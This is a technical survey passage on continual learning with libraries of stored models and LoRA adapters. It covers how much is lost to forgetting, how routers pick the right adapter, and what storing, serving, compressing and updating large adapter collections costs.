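Hess and colleagues tested whether a network's loss of features specific to old tasks matters for new ones. They compared a sequentially trained network with the full set of its copies, one saved after each task. Training was identical in both cases, so the copies contained only what the single network had learned at some point. To test the copies together, they computed each copy's features for an image and trained a new head on all of these features joined into one long list.

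On the task that neither system had trained on, the saved copies' features ended up 36.5 points better than an untrained network's, compared with 24.9 points for the single network.

Hess and colleagues also state that, leaving aside the first task, the copies improved by 27.4% and the single network by 9.3%. At first these figures seem inconsistent with the others, because they differ by 18.1, while 36.5 and 24.9 differ by 11.6. They fit if they are relative gains over the accuracy after the first task, when the two systems are still the same. If that accuracy is a, then

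0.274a − 0.093a = 0.116, so a ≈ 0.64

The gains in percentage points then work out roughly as follows.

| | From task 1 | From tasks 2 to 19 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies | 18.9 | 17.6 | 36.5 |
| One sequentially trained network | 18.9 | 6.0 | 24.9 |

On this reading, the single network gained three times as much generally useful knowledge from the first task as from the next 18 combined. With the copies, the later tasks contributed almost as much as the first.

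The comparison favours the copies because 19 copies produce 19 times as many features, and more features can make classes easier to separate. Hess and colleagues therefore reduced the features to the number one network produces, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. The copies then did slightly worse, but still clearly better than the single network. However, the reduced features still come from 19 networks, and combining several networks often helps even when they have all learned the same thing. Some of the 11.6 points may therefore have nothing to do with forgetting.

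The test also takes more computation with every task, because each image has to pass through all the copies. Hess and colleagues present the copies as a way to measure what is lost through forgetting, not as a practical method. The gain depends on using all the copies, since the last one is the sequentially trained network. If a library used only its latest copy for a new task, that task would get the 24.9-point features no matter how many older copies were stored.

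#### No forgetting, and less to build on

Hess and colleagues ran the same test on several methods for preventing forgetting. The first column of figures is the average accuracy of a new head on each task's data, right after the network trained on that task. The second is the improvement over an untrained network on the unseen task.

| | Accuracy on the current task, % | Improvement on the unseen task, points |
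|---|---|---|
| Saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1 | 30.9 |
| A weight penalty similar to EWC | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

PackNet forgot nothing but accumulated the least knowledge, while Learning without Forgetting lost some of what it had learned but accumulated far more. A method can therefore avoid forgetting without accumulating much knowledge. PackNet scored only 5.4 points below ordinary training, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so that comparison is less certain than its 17-point deficit against the saved copies.

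Hess and colleagues think PackNet did badly because each task has its own mask, which makes the features for one task unlike those for another. A shortage of free weights probably contributed. Hess's team pruned 75% of the weights at each stage, so if each task kept a quarter of the free weights, only about 0.6% of the network was left to train for the 19th. In Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments, PackNet had only three tasks to add and started from a network that already had good general features.

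Hess and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but ordinary sequential training soon eroded its general features. Freezing the base model would have preserved them. But if each adapter is trained separately on that frozen base, a new task starts from the same point after a hundred tasks as after one. Training on one task changes nothing that another task uses, which prevents both forgetting and the accumulation of knowledge.

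## Choosing the right stored model for an input

A library of frozen models can give a wrong answer even when every model in it still works perfectly, because the system may choose the wrong model for an input. For example, it may run the model for the digits 0 and 1 on an image of a 7.

In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured how much this can reduce accuracy. They tested the masking method HAT and a similar one, SupSup, which finds a separate subnetwork for each task inside one network. Both methods forget almost nothing. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

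| | HAT | SupSup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, task identity given | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| 10 tasks, no task identity | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| 20 tasks, task identity given | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| 20 tasks, no task identity | 25.6 | 34.7 |

Without task identity, the system computes the outputs for every task and picks the class with the highest output. If it classifies an image correctly this way, it would also do so with the task identity, so removing the identity can only reduce the number of correct answers. HAT lost about half of its correct answers with 10 tasks and 70% with 20. The 20 smaller tasks were slightly easier to solve but much harder to tell apart.

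### The probability of the task and of the class

Kim and colleagues split the problem into two factors. For an input x,

P(class j of task k | x) = P(task k | x) · P(class j | x, task k)

This assumes that every input belongs to exactly one task and one class. A stored model supplies the last factor, the probability of each class within its own task. The probability of the task has to come from a router, the procedure that decides which stored model handles an input.

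For example, a library might have only two models, one for the digits 0 and 1 and one for 6 and 7, and receive an image of a 7. A good router might give the 6-and-7 task a probability of 0.7, and a poor router might give it 0.4. The figures in this example are invented.

| Answer | Probability within its task | With the good router | With the poor router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
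| 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 |

The system answers "7" with the good router and "1" with the poor one, though the stored models are the same. It would also answer "1" if it had no router and used the more confident model's answer. The model for 0 and 1 gives "1" a probability of 0.95 because a 7 looks more like a 1 than a 0, and its two probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the image shows. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an input belongs to its task.

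Kim and colleagues show that if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the total loss is exactly the loss on the task plus the loss on the class within the task. With the poor router, this is 0.916 + 0.105, or about 1.02. A perfect model for 6 and 7 would remove only the 0.105. Freezing a library keeps the loss within the task from getting worse but does nothing about the loss on the task.

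### Recognising inputs from other tasks

Choosing the right stored model would be easier if each model could also estimate whether an input belongs to its task, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors for all the tasks yield good task identification, and that the converse also holds. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives the task probabilities. With two detectors, outputs of 0.9 for the digits 6 and 7 and 0.3 for 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

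CSI is a detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of foreign inputs. Training each of HAT's tasks with CSI raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 10 tasks and no task identity, from 41.1% to 63.3%. CSI also raised accuracy with the task identity given, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but that explains only a small part of the gain. Accuracy without the task identity rose from 49% to 69% of the accuracy with it.

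Separately trained models may also produce outputs on different scales, so the largest output doesn't always come from the model that best matches the input. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a multiplier and a shift for each task, using a small store of old images. With 20 tasks, this raised accuracy from 54.6% to 58.0%.

Their theory describes what a library needs but, as they acknowledge, not how to build it. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary detector is also unsuitable because it ignores the other tasks the system has learned. They replace it with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well an input fits one task with how well it fits the alternatives. A 7 may fit the 0-and-1 task moderately well, but this matters less if it fits the 6-and-7 task much better.

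### Trained gates and stored averages

The most direct way to get a router is to train a gate, a small network that takes an input and outputs a weight for each stored adapter. But if the tasks arrive one at a time, the gate can forget. While it trains on the 6-and-7 task alone, the newest adapter is the right choice for every example, so the gate can learn to choose that adapter for every input. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) say in *CaLLM* that trained routers are highly susceptible to this forgetting and also need extra loss terms to stop a few adapters from handling all the inputs.

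CaLLM avoids training a router by storing an average for each adapter. It runs a batch of prompts through a frozen language model with all adapters off and averages the final layer's signals over the words and then over the prompts. The resulting list of numbers, e, represents the batch. Each adapter has a stored list of the same kind, p, called its prototype. The distance between them is

distance = 1 − (e · p) / (|e| |p|)

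which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. During training, CaLLM finds the nearest prototype and applies one of three rules:

- If the distance is at or below a threshold, it reuses that adapter, trains it further on the new data and moves its prototype halfway towards e.
- If the distance is above the threshold and there is room in the library, it creates a new adapter with e as its prototype.
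- If the distance is above the threshold and the library is full, it overwrites the adapter it has used least.

By default, the threshold is half the distance from the nearest prototype to its closest neighbour, so CaLLM makes finer distinctions where prototypes are crowded together. Suppose a new batch is 0.08 from the nearest prototype. If that prototype's closest neighbour is 0.20 from it, the threshold is 0.10 and CaLLM reuses the adapter. If the neighbour is only 0.12 from it, the threshold is 0.06 and CaLLM creates a new adapter.

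CaLLM doesn't permanently freeze its adapters, so any adapter it reuses can forget what it learned earlier. Each reuse also halves the weight of all earlier batches in the prototype, so after five reuses the first batch makes up only about 3% of it.

Celik and colleagues tested this on eight very different tasks, including code completion, science questions and text simplification, with a 12-billion-weight model. With room for eight adapters, CaLLM gave each task its own and lost nothing on earlier tasks. With room for six, it used one adapter for two arithmetic tasks, with little loss. With four, one adapter handled several unrelated tasks, and backward transfer fell to −0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With two, it was −0.25.

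When small batches from all eight tasks arrived in mixed order, however, the library with four adapters scored 0.42, compared with 0.39 for the one with eight, perhaps because related tasks kept returning to the same adapter and acted as replay for each other. Each setting was run only once, so the difference may not be reliable.

The test also made routing easier than it would be in many applications, where a user's question usually arrives alone. CaLLM chose an adapter once for a sample of prompts from the same task, and averaging over prompts removes much of the variation between them. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to iTAML, an earlier method that identifies the task from a batch of test images. When they gave it one image at a time, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 10 tasks was only 33.5%.

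### ContLoRA's density router

An average describes where a task's inputs lie but not how widely they spread. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) describes ContLoRA, an image recognition system that also stores some information about this spread. ContLoRA adds a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter for each task to a frozen, pretrained image network.

To route an image, ContLoRA first runs it through the network with no adapters, which gives a list of 768 numbers, z. For each class, the system has stored the mean μ of these lists over the training images. It also stores one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how images typically spread around the mean of their class. All classes share this matrix. The density of task j at z is then

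pⱼ(z) = average of N(z; μ_c, Σ) over the classes c in task j

where N is a bell curve centred on the class mean. The router picks the three tasks with the highest densities.

Suppose z were a single number and the spread within each class were 1. Task A has classes centred on 0 and 2, while task B has classes centred on 3 and 5. For an image with z = 2.4, leaving out a constant factor, the densities are

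task A: (0.056 + 0.923) / 2 = 0.490

task B: (0.835 + 0.034) / 2 = 0.435

When task A ranks first only narrowly, the image could easily belong to task B. To allow for such cases, ContLoRA runs the image through the network a second time with the three chosen adapters active together, each at a third of its full strength. A single classifier covering all the classes then predicts the class.

ContLoRA keeps no old images. It computes the classifier from each class's average features and the average products of pairs of features, which give exactly the same solution as fitting the classifier to all the training features. These features come from each task's own adapter at full strength, whereas at test time the system uses a blend of three adapters.

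### How overlap limits the router

Heidari and colleagues prove a bound on how often the router fails to rank the right task first. For images from task i,

P(error) ≤ sum of overlap(pᵢ, pⱼ) over the other tasks j + δᵢ

where

overlap(pᵢ, pⱼ) = ∫ min[pᵢ(z), pⱼ(z)] dz

The overlap is 0 if two densities never cover the same region and 1 if they are identical. The correction δᵢ allows for real images not following the fitted bell curves. It is the difference between the actual share of task i's images that fall where some other task's density is at least as high as task i's and the share that the fitted density predicts.

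With two tasks of one class each, the bound is twice the true error rate if the bell curves are exact. For a spread of 1 and means 2 apart, the overlap is 0.32 and the true error rate is 0.16. For means 4 apart, they are 0.046 and 0.023. The bound can become much looser with many tasks because it sums the overlaps, so 19 competitors that each overlap by 0.05 give a bound of 0.95. Dividing the sum by three bounds the chance that the right task isn't among the top three. Heidari and colleagues don't report the bound's value on their benchmarks.

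The bound still shows that routing depends on the overlaps, which come from the frozen network's features, so training better adapters can't reduce them. Each new task adds a candidate and changes the shared covariance matrix, which changes the densities of all the old tasks. An image from an old task can therefore go to different adapters than before, even though none of the adapters has changed.

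Choosing the wrong adapter can cause forgetting even when the stored adapters are frozen. ContLoRA forgot 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, measured from the best earlier score on each task. When Heidari and colleagues supplied the right adapter for every image, it forgot only 1.3 points. Some forgetting is still possible then because the system recomputes the shared classifier as new classes arrive.

### Accuracy with and without task identity

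Heidari and colleagues tested ContLoRA on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, and on ImageNet-R and CUB-200, each split into 10 tasks. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, and CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. All results are percentages.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with task identity given | 96.90 | 86.15 | 89.81 |
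| Accuracy of the default system | 88.55 | 73.33 | 86.99 |
| Accuracy with all adapters always on | 84.55 | 75.15 | 86.30 |
| Right task ranked first | 88.0 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Right task in the top three | 96.2 | 83.5 | 98.1 |

Supplying the correct task identity added 8.4 points on CIFAR-100, 12.8 on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on CUB-200. The gain was largest on ImageNet-R, where the router most often chose the wrong task. Different classes in that dataset share artistic styles, so the frozen features separate the tasks less well.

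The figures with task identity rely on information the system won't have, so they are not a realistic target. They also exceed the joint training results (92.90%, 81.69% and 87.79%), although joint training used a different adapter size and training schedule.

The simpler system in the table's third row has no router and adds up the outputs of all its adapters for every image. It beat ContLoRA by 1.8 points on ImageNet-R, so a library with a poor router can do worse than one with no router. But on CIFAR-100, the simpler system scored only 55.5% on the first task at the end of the sequence, while ContLoRA scored 85.7%. Its average was closer to ContLoRA's because it did better on most of the later tasks.

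### Why better routing did not always help

A router that finds the right task more often would presumably make the whole system more accurate. Heidari and colleagues compared their router with one that fits a separate, more complicated density to each task without using the class labels. Both systems used the same adapters.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task first, separate densities | 83.4 | 46.7 | 77.1 |
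| Right task first, shared covariance | 88.0 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Final accuracy, separate densities | 88.71 | 72.73 | 86.99 |
| Final accuracy, shared covariance | 88.55 | 73.33 | 86.99 |

On ImageNet-R, the better router ranked the right task first for 23 percentage points more of the images, but final accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Accuracy didn't change on CUB-200 and fell slightly on CIFAR-100.

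This is partly because the system uses the top three adapters at equal strength. Moving the right task from third place to first therefore changes nothing, and even when the right adapter enters the top three, it supplies only a third of the total adjustment.

A wrong adapter is also often good enough, because all the adapters make small changes to the same base model, which already has useful features for most of the images. When ContLoRA used only the top-ranked adapter, the router chose the wrong one for about 10% of the bird images, but accuracy was 88.10%, 1.7 points lower than when the task identity was given. On CIFAR-100, the router was wrong for 12% of the images, and accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with task identity. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the default system because the versions with and without task identity both use a single adapter at full strength and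 differ only in how they choose it.

The last reason is that the classifier learned from features that one adapter produced at full strength, and a blend produces somewhat different features. In an earlier version of the system with a different classifier, running the three adapters at full strength instead of a third each lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 70.5% to 44.4%. Blending three adapters helps only when the router isn't already reliable. Compared with using one adapter, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on ImageNet-R but lowered it by 1.1 points on CUB-200, where the router was more reliable.

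Heidari and colleagues also tried running the top three tasks' adapters separately on ImageNet-R and choosing the highest-scoring answer. This did about two points worse than blending the adapters, which fits the earlier example of the model that classified a 7 as a 1 with high confidence.

A growing library also has to detect when an input belongs to none of its tasks, because it then needs a new model. Heidari and colleagues score each task by its log-density minus the average log-density of the other tasks, a correction similar in spirit to Lin and colleagues' likelihood ratio. The correction never changes which task ranks first for an image, but it makes scores more comparable between images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the chance that an image from a known task scored higher than one from a new task from 76% to 86%. On ImageNet-R, which was much harder, every method they tried accepted about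 80% or more of the images from new tasks when the threshold was set to accept 95% of those from known tasks. ContLoRA itself doesn't have to make this decision, since its designers specify where each task begins.

### Matching a question to representative tasks

ContLoRA needs statistics from each task's training data, which are often unavailable for adapters that other people have published. More than 2,300 adapters exist for a single version of Llama 2, an open language model. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents LoRAuter, which works without that training data.

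LoRAuter starts from a list of representative tasks, each with up to 200 labelled examples. It tests the adapters on these examples and records the best one for each task. To save computation, it tries all the adapters on a few examples, drops the weaker ones and keeps testing the others. This took less than half as many tests as trying every adapter equally often. A separate text model then turns some of each task's questions into lists of numbers, which LoRAuter averages to represent the task.

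For each question, LoRAuter finds the three tasks whose averages are closest to it and runs their recorded adapters together, giving more weight to closer tasks. The selection time therefore depends on the number of representative tasks, not the number of adapters.

Dhasade and colleagues tested this with 48 language tasks and one adapter trained for each. They scored every method as a percentage of the performance of the adapter trained for the question's own task. With the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, LoRAuter scored 101.2%. Scores can exceed 100% because adapters for related tasks can help, but with only 50 test questions per task, the extra 1.2% may be chance.

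When each question's own task and adapter were removed from the library, so that LoRAuter had to use adapters for other tasks, it scored 88.4%, compared with 83.2% for the best competing method. With labelled examples of the missing task, but still no adapter for it, LoRAuter scored 92.7%. The examples help because the system can use them to find which existing adapter works best on the new task, rather than estimating this from the similarity between questions.

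LoRAuter also worked well with a large, disorderly library. When Dhasade and colleagues replaced the 48 adapters with 1,567 public ones, whose quality and training data they didn't control, the score on unseen tasks fell only from 88.4% to 85.7%. This is good evidence that a router can use other people's adapters, but the library was fixed during each test, so the experiments don't show how well the router handles old questions as hundreds of new tasks are added.

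### Letting the language model choose

The routers described so far choose before the model starts to answer, but a long task may need different abilities at different stages. *WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model change adapters as it works, in the same way that it calls a search engine or another tool. One call loads a named adapter and another removes it, and only one adapter is active at a time. The calls and their results stay in the model's working text, so each adapter continues from what the previous ones did.

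Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for research questions that require searching the web. They trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing. Each adapter's training examples included the earlier work on the question and ended with the tool call that returns control.

In one version, the model chooses the adapters itself, within some limits on repetition. In the other, the software loads them in a fixed order. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 45.5% with the fixed order and 43.2% when the model chose. Both scored higher than fine-tuning the whole model (42.8%) and a single adapter as large as the three combined (38.7%). Letting the model choose worked better than the fixed order on two benchmarks, including GAIA, a varied set of tasks for general assistants, where the scores were 46.6% and 40.8%.

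To test whether the library could grow, Shi and colleagues trained a fourth adapter for calculating with code and added its name and description to the list of available adapters. They left the base model and the other three adapters unchanged.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScience | 200 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| SciBench | 575 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| DS-1000 | 100 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

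The score on GAIA also rose by one point. These gains amount to about five, three, two and one extra correct answers, so any of them could be due to chance. The more useful result is that the new adapter did little harm, since the system called it only twice on 80 tasks that needed no calculation.

They also trained the writing adapter further on new examples of scientific writing, leaving the planning and searching adapters unchanged. With the fixed order of adapters, quality scores for finished reports rose from 58.3 to 60.7 on one benchmark and from 26.5 to 27.7 on another. But the updated adapter predicted its older writing examples slightly less well, with average loss per token rising from 0.46 to 0.50. Updating a stored adapter without replay can therefore make it forget some of its earlier training, even though the other adapters are unaffected.

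Choosing among three or four adapters with clearly different jobs is a fairly easy routing problem. Shi and colleagues say that it is unclear how many adapters a model could reliably tell apart, and that repeatedly adding or updating adapters might change its choices even if the other adapters stay the same.

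## The cost of storing, running and updating a growing library

A library may be too expensive even if it preserves everything learned and usually selects the right model. It has four separate costs, which grow at different rates. For adapters on one base model, they grow roughly as follows.

| Cost | How it grows |
|---|---|
| Storage | In proportion to the number of tasks |
| Computation per input | Hardly at all, if the system runs a fixed number of adapters |
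| Search for the right entry | With the number of entries or tasks the router compares, though each comparison is cheap |
| Maintenance | With the number of entries times the number of changes that affect them |

### The size of an adapter

For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the two thin matrices of a rank-r LoRA adapter together hold

r(d_in + d_out) weights

Take a vision transformer, an image network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them in 12 layers. In each layer, a matrix of 768 by 2,304 computes the signals that patches use to exchange information. A rank-8 adapter on that matrix alone needs

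8 × (768 + 2,304) = 24,576 weights per layer

24,576 × 12 = 294,912 weights per task

At four bytes per weight, this takes 1.18 MB. The network's main matrices hold about 85 million weights, or 340 MB, so a full copy of them takes 288 times as much space.

| | 1 task | 20 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy for each task | 340 MB | 6.8 GB | 3.4 TB |
| One base model plus adapters | 341 MB | 363 MB | 12.1 GB |

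Storage grows linearly in both rows, but much faster for full copies than for adapters. Neither is expensive to keep on disk. At the price Cho and colleagues give, less than $25 a month per terabyte, 10,000 full copies would cost up to $85 a month and 10,000 adapters about 30 cents. The difference matters more in the memory of a GPU, the processor that runs the network. An 80 GB GPU has room for all 10,000 adapters but only about 235 full copies.

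Adapters for language models are much larger. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. The median rank was 16, and the median file for a base model with eight billion weights was about 168 MB. Ten thousand files of that size would take up 1.7 TB, far more than a GPU can hold. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a case in which 500 adapters of 2 GB each take up a terabyte.

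Progressive networks grow faster because each new column has connections from all the older ones. With N tasks, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of columns, which is 190 for 20 tasks and about 50 million for 10,000. If the connections between each pair took as much space as one of the 1.18 MB adapters, they would need 224 MB for 20 tasks and 59 TB for 10,000, on top of the columns themselves. Computation also grows, because the newest column needs signals from the older ones to run.

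### Smaller adapters

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, make the size of an adapter independent of the width of the base model. They first approximate each weight matrix W by its r strongest directions, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

W ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

Each task then changes the matrix by

change = U Σ R Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the base model and stay frozen. Each task adds only R, which has r × r weights. On the vision transformer above, r = 32 would give 32² × 12 = 12,288 weights, or 49 KB, per task.

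For the language model T5-Large, Latent-LoRA needed 147,000 weights per task, compared with 2.36 million for ordinary rank-8 adapters. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, it needed 82,000, compared with 6.55 million. Latent-LoRA needed fewer weights for Llama 2, although it is the larger model, because fewer of its matrices were given adapters.

In principle, the restriction limits what an adapter can learn, because it can only recombine directions that are already strong in the base model. The experiments didn't show lower scores. On two orderings of 15 varied language tasks, Latent-LoRA averaged 48.6% and 49.8% with T5-Large, compared with 46.8% and 47.3% for the best earlier method. But Latent-LoRA also has a different router, similar to ContLoRA's, which may account for much of the gain. When all the adapters were added together without a router, the small adapters beat O-LoRA on three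 of four task sequences. Neither comparison shows whether a small adapter learns a single task as well as an ordinary one.

The router also takes space. It stores one covariance matrix for the whole library, which has 5,120 × 5,120 entries for the 13-billion-weight model. This takes as much space as 320 of the adapters the router chooses between, so the saving becomes large only when the library is large.

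### Compressing adapters together

Latent-LoRA requires adapters trained in its own format. Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, compress ordinary LoRA adapters after training, using what they have in common. They approximate adapter i by

BᵢAᵢ ≈ U Sᵢ Vᵀ

where all the adapters share U and V, and only the small r × r matrix Sᵢ is specific to adapter i. Here U and V come from the collection of adapters, not from the base model.

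Sharing one pair U and V works badly if the adapters are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 adapters are the same size and, written as long lists of numbers, all at right angles to each other. Gabrielsson and colleagues prove that one shared pair of rank r can then keep at most r²/1,000 of their total squared size, or 26% when r = 16. They therefore sort large collections into groups of similar adapters and give each group its own U and V. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 1,000 separate rank-16 adapters take 131 million weights, while 25 groups of rank 16 would take about 3.5 million.

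The researchers trained adapters for 1,000 language tasks on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Compression kept at least 99% of the adapters' performance as long as the relative reconstruction error stayed below 0.6. That is a large error, so much of what an adapter stores apparently has little effect on its answers. With more than 1,000 adapters in use, the compressed library handled 1.6 times as many requests per second as the uncompressed one with the same GPU memory, and reached 80% of the speed of serving a single adapter. The speed test used random adapters and only 40% of the GPU's memory. Compression helps most when memory is short, so the gain would probably be smaller with more memory available.

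A growing library has to repeat the compression periodically. Gabrielsson and colleagues suggest running new adapters uncompressed until a background job recomputes the shared matrices. *LoRASpace* (2026), which compresses adapters for image generation, gives a reason not to keep the old matrices. Under heavy compression, images made with a basis computed from the same collection of adapters had a similarity of 0.967 to the uncompressed results. The similarity fell to 0.901 with a basis from a different collection, close to the 0.877 for a random basis.

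Recomputing U and V slightly changes every old adapter, even without retraining, so freezing no longer guarantees that the adapters stay exactly the same. An operator who needs that guarantee can keep the original files on disk, which costs little, and treat the compressed versions as temporary copies.

### Running many adapters from one base model

A system can add BA to W in advance, which makes the adapted model exactly as fast as the base, but that copy of W then serves only one adapter. It can instead keep W unchanged and compute Wx + BAx, which lets requests for different adapters share one base model. For the vision transformer's 768 × 2,304 matrix, computing BAx adds 24,576 multiplications to the about 1.77 million for Wx, or 1.4%.

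The real slowdown is larger because GPUs are inefficient at many small calculations. *MinT* (2026), which describes a system for training and running adapters, reports 15.6 tokens per second for a four-billion-weight model with a separate adapter and 20.6 with the adapter merged into the weights. But loading the adapter took 0.04 seconds, while producing and loading a merged model took 72 seconds. Merging makes sense for one heavily used task, while separate adapters make sense for many tasks that each get little traffic.

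Speeding up the base model can increase the share of running time spent on adapters. Many systems store the base weights at lower precision to save time, but according to *EpiLoRA* (2026), the adapter calculations still take about as long in current software. Merging the adapter into the base weights is not a reliable fix, because rounding the merged weights to the lower precision can erase the adapter's small changes.

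S-LoRA, introduced in 2023, set the pattern for current systems. According to Kliukovkin, it keeps all adapters in the computer's ordinary memory, copies those in use to the GPU, and processes requests for different adapters in one batch. Its developers tested it with up to 2,000 adapters and reported up to four times the throughput of running separate copies of the model, each with an adapter merged in. Its code is now archived, but widely used open-source engines such as vLLM and SGLang have adopted similar techniques.

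MinT adds another level of storage. Its developers built a catalogue of a million adapters on disk. Each engine keeps a few hundred of them in ordinary memory and uses at most 64 in one batch. *Macaron-V1* (2026) cautions that these aren't a million independently trained models with different behaviour, so the catalogue shows only that the storage system scales.

This arrangement depends on most requests going to a few adapters. Kliukovkin cites a provider with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received over 70% of requests. If requests are spread widely, the system has to keep loading adapters. In one MinT test, this loading pushed the longest 5% of waits above 20 seconds, even for users whose adapters were already loaded. MinT now prepares a new adapter in the background before anyone can select it.

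Most research systems have not been tested with a large library. Of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's survey, only ten had any test with 1,000 or more adapters. Among the 47 whose developers state how many adapters their main experiment used, the median was 20.

Language models save intermediate results for the text they have already processed, but results saved under one adapter are generally invalid under another. A system like WeAct, which switches adapters halfway through a task, may therefore have to reprocess the earlier text after each switch.

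### The cost of searching

Finding an entry takes little computation compared with running the model. Suppose a library like ContLoRA held 10,000 tasks of ten classes each. Comparing an image's 768 features with 100,000 class averages would take about 77 million multiplications. One pass through the vision transformer takes roughly 17 billion, because all 85 million weights apply to each of about 200 patches. ContLoRA's second pass through the network therefore takes far more computation than the search.

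Dhasade and colleagues point out that some routers scale worse because they choose adapters separately at every layer, so the number of comparisons is proportional to the number of adapters times the number of layers. LoRAuter avoids this, but it has to test adapters on representative tasks. With 1,567 adapters, 48 tasks and 200 examples per task, full testing would take 15 million runs of the model, so LoRAuter drops weak adapters early. Each adapter added later would need up to 9,600 more runs. Search takes little compute for each question but can take a lot to set up, and choosing the wrong adapter is usually a bigger problem than the compute spent on search.

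### Correcting a fact in many entries

Suppose a tax authority moves a filing deadline, and 300 of a library's 10,000 adapters have learned the old date. Correcting the base model may not help, because an adapter can override it. Someone has to find the 300 adapters, write new training examples, retrain the adapters and check the results. An adapter's weights include no list of the facts it has learned, so finding the 300 could mean testing all 10,000, which at 20 questions each would produce 200,000 answers to check.

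Retraining an adapter also removes the protection that freezing gave it, as with WeAct's writing adapter. A single network needs the correction in only one place, but the damage from a bad correction can spread to all its tasks, as it did when Qwen3-4B learned twenty invented facts. A library limits the damage to the edited entries, and the operator can restore the old version of any of them. A library is therefore safer to correct, but it takes more work because the operator must change every entry that repeats the fact. Storing common parts once, as modules that several models share, would reduce both storage and this duplication.

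### Replacing the base model

A new base model can affect every entry in the library at once. In the two-weight example, the base (1, 1) plus the correction (2, 0) gives the right answer of 3 on task B. If a new base has the weights (0, 2), it solves task A just as well, but adding the old correction gives (2, 2). The answer to task B then falls to 2, because the correction fits only the base it was trained on.

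*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) tests whether adapters transfer between seven image models, each with its own adapter for the same tasks. When a model received the sum of the other six models' adapters, its average accuracy stayed close to its accuracy with no adapter.

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the loss for adapters that learn one phone user's preferences. For each of 19 people, they trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film, then changed the base model. Three of the changes were upgrades to a new generation with a different design. The fourth, a "refresh", changed only the weights of Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

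| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5 to Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| New base, general tagging adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| New base, old adapter copied | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits only in part | 51.6 |
| New base, retrained on the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 58.3 |
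| New base, trained on the old model's answers | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

In the refresh, the copied adapter beat the general adapter by only about half as much as a retrained adapter did. The copied adapter also changed 23% of the answers that had been right. Starting further training from it didn't help either.

The last row is Heirloom's own method. The old base and old adapter label films from the user's history with a probability for each tag, and the new adapter is trained to match those probabilities. This needs no record of the user's tags and came within 1.7 points of retraining in every case, but it does need the old model and some suitable inputs. On one phone, moving a single adapter to the four-billion-weight model took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery. That is acceptable overnight for one user, but a central library would have to repeat it for every adapter it stores.

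Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate what a company would spend on training adapters for each new base model. If one adapter takes four hours to train on an A100 GPU, 2,000 adapters take 8,000 GPU-hours. That comes to about $30,000 at the rental price Cho and colleagues give, which is just over $30 an hour for eight such GPUs. Training 10,000 adapters would cost $150,000, while storing them at the median size of 168 MB would cost about $42 a month.

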